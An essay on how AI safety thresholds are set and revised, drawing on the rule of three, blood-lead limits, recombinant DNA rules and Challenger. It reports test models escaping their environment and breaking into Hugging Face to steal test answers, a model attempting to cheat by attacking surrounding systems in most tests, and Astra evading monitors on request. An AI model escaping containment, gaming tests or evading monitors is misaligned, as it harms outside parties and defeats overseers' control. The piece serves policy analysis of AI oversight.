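If a government sets the threshold, companies don't need to agree on one among themselves. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and partners including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute argued that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They also asked for mandatory independent audits.

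*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, has the most detailed plan for doing so. The national standards institute, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

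This would address several kinds of pressure. A company could not change the threshold itself, its examiners would not depend on its launch schedule, and its American rivals would have the same obligations. Foreign developers would not have them unless other countries adopted the scale. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* argues for shared international standards, with common measurements and incident reports.

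The proposal is modeled on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear categories are a poor guide because they depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds, and AI capability has no comparable unit of measurement. Biosafety levels are a better guide, since experts assign them by judging how a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and whether doctors can treat it. Six months is very little time to make similar judgments about AI, because AISI needed almost that long to build a single cyber test.

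Official limits also come under pressure. President Trump ordered the radiation rules to be reconsidered, and AI companies would lobby the agencies that wrote the scale. Anthropic has already drafted a federal bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. A single agency is easier to hold responsible for a decision, but also easier to lobby.

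The government has to publish whatever it chooses, because a shared threshold relieves competitive pressure only if each developer can see that its rivals face it too. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month, and it was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes it as a licensing system in all but name and notes that the public doesn't know which models it covers.

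## How should a threshold change after an accident, or after years without one?

After an accident, people will argue that a company's or government's threshold was too high, and after years without an accident, they will argue that it was too strict. The second argument is harder to assess because it relies on things that didn't happen.

### What a quiet record proves

Suppose a developer has released *n* models without a catastrophe. If the releases were independent and each had the same chance of causing one, the highest risk per release still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, unless *n* is very small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies to a model that fails every run of a cyber test.

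After 100 releases without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk per release is about 3%. That record is strong evidence against frequent catastrophes. If the true risk were 10% per release, the chance of 100 quiet releases would be about one in 38,000. But the record is also compatible with an average of one catastrophe every 40 releases, which almost nobody would accept. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 quiet releases.

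Even the 3% is too optimistic, because new models are usually more capable than old ones, so their releases are not comparable trials. If the first 95 of the 100 models were too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, only the last five are evidence about dangerous models, and the upper bound rises to 45%. If only the newest model is capable enough, the bound rises to 95%.

Each release is also an unfinished trial. A flight ends when the aircraft lands, but attackers may take a year to find a use for a model, and published weights stay available indefinitely. The newest models matter most and have the shortest records. The releases are not independent either, because a developer often protects many models with similar filters. If a hundred releases rely on one untested filter, they may be closer to one trial than to a hundred.

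Finally, a record without accidents is evidence about both the models and the safeguards used at the time. A developer that removes a filter because nothing has gone wrong can't rely on that record to predict what will happen without the filter.

### Blood lead

American health authorities have repeatedly lowered the blood lead level at which they consider a child's exposure a concern. It was 60 micrograms per decilitre in the 1960s, then fell to 40 in 1970, 30 in 1975, 25 in 1985, 10 in 1991, 5 in 2012 and 3.5 in 2021.

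The early levels were high because doctors were looking for obvious poisoning, such as seizures and swelling of the brain. A child with a level of 40 usually seemed healthy. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in baby teeth from children in two Massachusetts towns. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning, but those with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least.

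Later studies found effects at much lower levels. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children from seven long-running studies. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a rise from 10 to 20 with a further loss of 1.9. Each extra microgram seemed to do more damage below 10, the level of concern at the time, than above it.

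In the late 1970s, about 88% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Doctors could have cited millions of apparently healthy children as evidence that the limit was safe, because nobody could see a loss of a few IQ points in a single child.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based the last two reductions on children's exposure instead. By 2012 it knew of no safe level, so it stopped looking for one and chose the level that only the most exposed 2.5% of young children exceeded. This level falls as children's exposure falls, and using it directs help to those who need it most. The same method would work badly for AI, because a threshold that covered only the most capable 2.5% of models would rise as models improved, even if the dangerous level stayed the same.

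### Recombinant DNA

Rules can also be too strict at first. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research it funded. The rules banned some experiments and required one of four levels of containment for the rest, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories.

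Nobody reported an illness caused by recombinant DNA in the next few years, but researchers did not rely on that alone. British studies had already found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* usually disappeared from volunteers' guts within days. In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn this strain into an epidemic one by accident. NIH scientists then tested the feared scenario directly by putting the DNA of a virus that readily infects mice into the bacteria in a maximum-containment laboratory. They gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

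NIH relaxed the rules in late 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s. Under new procedures, it had to publish major proposals for public comment, consult a committee that included people from outside biology, and find that a change posed no significant risk to health or the environment.

The historian Susan Wright has argued that scientists' and companies' interests also drove the relaxation of the rules, and that the evidence covered fewer hazards than its supporters suggested. She has a point about the evidence, because most of the tests used one weakened strain, and an experiment on one virus can't show what others would do. But NIH kept stricter rules for work with dangerous microbes, and decades of routine use in thousands of laboratories have given little reason to think NIH was wrong to relax the rules for ordinary experiments.

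### Challenger

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings in the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them, but the shuttle returned safely. Engineers then tested damaged rings and calculated how much rubber could burn away before a joint leaked. Managers accepted erosion below that amount.

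The damage got worse. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through the main ring in one joint and only the backup ring held, but NASA kept flying. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the later disaster, objected to NASA's claim of a safety margin because the rings were not supposed to erode at all.

In January 1986, the night before *Challenger* was due to launch in unusually cold weather, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying. The coldest previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and its booster joints had some of the worst damage. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. A booster joint failed shortly after launch, and all seven people on board died.

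Before the Challenger accident, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as about 12% per flight. According to Feynman, NASA's managers put the risk at around one in 100,000, while many of the engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. Demonstrating the managers' figure would have taken some 300,000 flights without a loss.

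Ring damage had also been more common on cold flights, a warning that a count of safe landings could not show. The presidential commission on the disaster found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. Participants in the prelaunch discussion had compared temperatures only among the flights with damage, so the pattern was hard to see.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, including a formal review before every flight. Each review started from what the previous one had accepted, so the reviews did not stop the drift.

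Biologists and NASA's engineers both had tests, data and committees. They differed mainly in how bad results would affect their rules. If the mice had fallen ill, NIH would have had a strong reason to keep its rules. NASA responded to worse damage by widening its definition of acceptable damage. Anyone who wants to change a threshold should therefore have to say what evidence would have led them to change it in the opposite direction. It also helps to run tests without putting people at risk. The biologists risked some mice in a sealed laboratory, whereas every shuttle flight tested the joints with a crew on board.

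### From Hugging Face to Astra

In July 2026 an AI test harmed a company outside the laboratory. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later.

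OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, without the filters it uses for released models. The models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to take the answers to the test. They also accessed four accounts on other services. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, which it had never intended to release.

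Nobody had been monitoring the prototype. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the reason as having underestimated what it could do.

On 7 August OpenAI warned that Astra, a model that had played no part in the July incident, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

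On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. Its two-week pause in some training had ended, but its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released it two days later with extra monitoring, but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could also interrupt work unrelated to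 cybersecurity.

OpenAI built a test based on the July incident, in which models faced very hard tasks and could try to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The card also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to, so a monitor that flags nothing is somewhat weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for earlier models.

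### Did the threshold do its job?

OpenAI says the framework worked, since the company strengthened Astra's safeguards before release. OpenAI also believes the safeguards on its released products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and Tyler Johnson of the watchdog Midas Project both argue that at least one of the models in the July incident seemed to meet the definition of Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI didn't answer *Fortune*'s question about whether any of them did.

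The definition allows either view. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, which one break-in does not show. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. This second criterion is closer to what happened, but the model meets it only if Hugging Face counts as hardened. The threshold needs a clearer definition if experts can't agree on whether a model has crossed it after that model has broken into a real company.

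A company that controls the date of a designation can also control whether the strictest promises attached to it take effect. OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before it declared Astra Critical. By then it considered its safeguards adequate, so the promise to halt development never formally applied. This may have made little practical difference, because OpenAI had been treating Astra as possibly Critical since 7 August.

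An earlier dispute was about safeguards at the lower, High level. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections its framework required against misbehaviour by the model itself. California's law obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the accusation also had legal weight. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, an ability GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. The July models reportedly worked by themselves for days, and Johnson asked where the safeguards were this time.

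The threshold seems to have worked fairly well as a condition for releasing Astra. It did not prevent the July accident, and a lower threshold might not have either, because OpenAI had misjudged the prototype's abilities. The safeguards were also weakest during the test meant to reveal those abilities. TGN1412's developers also relied on a mistaken prediction, but they could have limited the harm by giving the drug to one volunteer first.

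The better remedy is to base precautions during testing on what a model can reach, such as the internet or other companies' systems, as well as on how capable its developer thinks it is. OpenAI has partly done this by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If it underestimated another prototype badly enough, that prototype could still be tested without monitoring.

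A lack of accidents could also cause a threshold to drift. OpenAI has rated two released models Critical, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Even if neither ever causes serious harm, that record would be compatible with a 78% chance of serious harm from each release, so it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that the Critical level was too cautious.

### What OpenAI has published since

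OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December, but it has described some of what may go into it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

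A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises the procedure:

1. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety argument.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review both. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
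4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem undermines the safety argument, OpenAI pauses all the runs that depend on it.

After a serious incident, the company is also supposed to look for the cause, notify affected outsiders quickly and publish its findings. It was still putting these guidelines into practice in September.

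Several of these steps address what went wrong at NASA. The engineers who opposed the launch had no veto, and managers expected them to prove that flying was unsafe. Under the guidelines, an unanswered alert stops the run, so nobody has to prove danger first. But the vetoes belong to senior leaders, who are also under the most pressure to keep training. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a bad run, at least one would stop it 87.5% of the time, but that chance would stay close to 50% if all three gave way to the same pressure.

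Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can control the pace of AI development, even with outside auditors. He argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the decision will depend on unprincipled judgement, and commercial pressure will tend to determine the outcome. He also thinks a rule against dangerous releases acts too late, because someone could steal a developer's research before any release. This second objection is weaker against OpenAI's guidelines, which apply during training. The first is serious, because if reviewers approve most cases when nobody can write better ones, the procedure will mainly provide reassurance. This supports treating an unconvincing case as a reason to stop.

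It is also unclear who will apply the new framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had divided that team's work among other groups. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety.

### Rules for changing a threshold

Frontier safety frameworks usually allow for revision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update them as they learn more about the risks and improve their tests. The rules for changing a threshold matter as much as the first threshold, and they should be stricter for loosening than for tightening. Commercial pressure mostly favours loosening, and a mistaken loosening may do permanent harm, whereas tightening by mistake blocks some useful work until someone reverses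 it.

| Rule | To tighten a threshold | To loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | Act at any time | Wait for a scheduled review |
| Published reasons | Explain soon afterwards | Explain beforehand and allow time for comment |
| Outside approval | Not needed | Needed |
| Near-miss reports | One may be enough | A lack of reports is not enough |

If thresholds are too hard to loosen, they can only become stricter, as the American ban on carcinogenic food additives did when chemists got better at detecting them. Developers need a realistic way to show that a rule is unnecessary, as biologists had in the 1970s.

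Fixed review dates make people reconsider a threshold when there is no accident or product launch to influence them. But the dates can slip. The CDC planned to update its lead value every four years, but the first update took nine. A yearly review would also be too slow for AI. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks models can complete would grow almost sixfold in a year. Developers should also review a threshold after any serious incident or unexpectedly large jump in capability.

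Publishing reasons before a change gives critics time to find mistakes. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler noticed that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). Fortune reported that he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall about the update. A 30-day notice period would have let him object before the change took effect. With the same notice period, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before a launch without delaying the launch.

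An even stronger rule is to specify, when first setting a limit, the conditions for loosening it. Pachocki proposed something like this on 22 November. Developers would agree on a common limit, measured partly by perplexity, and would not cross it until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. One possible condition is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

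Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist didn't say where the first limit should be. He did publish scores for OpenAI's own models, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99, and the latest models score below 0.8. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

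The measure would need work. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. Developers could correct for this, but it would be harder to agree on a test for when they understood their models well enough to exceed the limit. Without one, they could lift the limit whenever waiting became inconvenient.

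Outside approval would make that less likely. OpenAI says that an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) argues that control over AI requires a person who can detect a problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and reverse the decision, and who has something to lose by failing to do so. McKee also wants evidence that the power to stop has been used or tested. By that standard, OpenAI's two-week pause counts in its favour, but an outside reviewer who could only comment on a new threshold would not be enough.

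McKee also proposes that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If building time keeps falling and checking time doesn't, outsiders would have a warning before any accident. Those figures would be fairly easy to publish, and one company could start without waiting for the others.

Near-miss reports provide evidence sooner than accidents do because near misses are more common. If a dangerous event happened in 30% of releases and one in 30 of those events became a catastrophe, a developer could expect about 30 warnings in 100 releases but only one catastrophe. The warnings help only if people treat them as signs that the safety margin is failing, but NASA treated its many near misses as successes.

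The aviation industry learned to share such warnings after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report mistakes directly to the agency that could punish them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

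AI developers have a similar reason to share what goes wrong in their tests. Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations.
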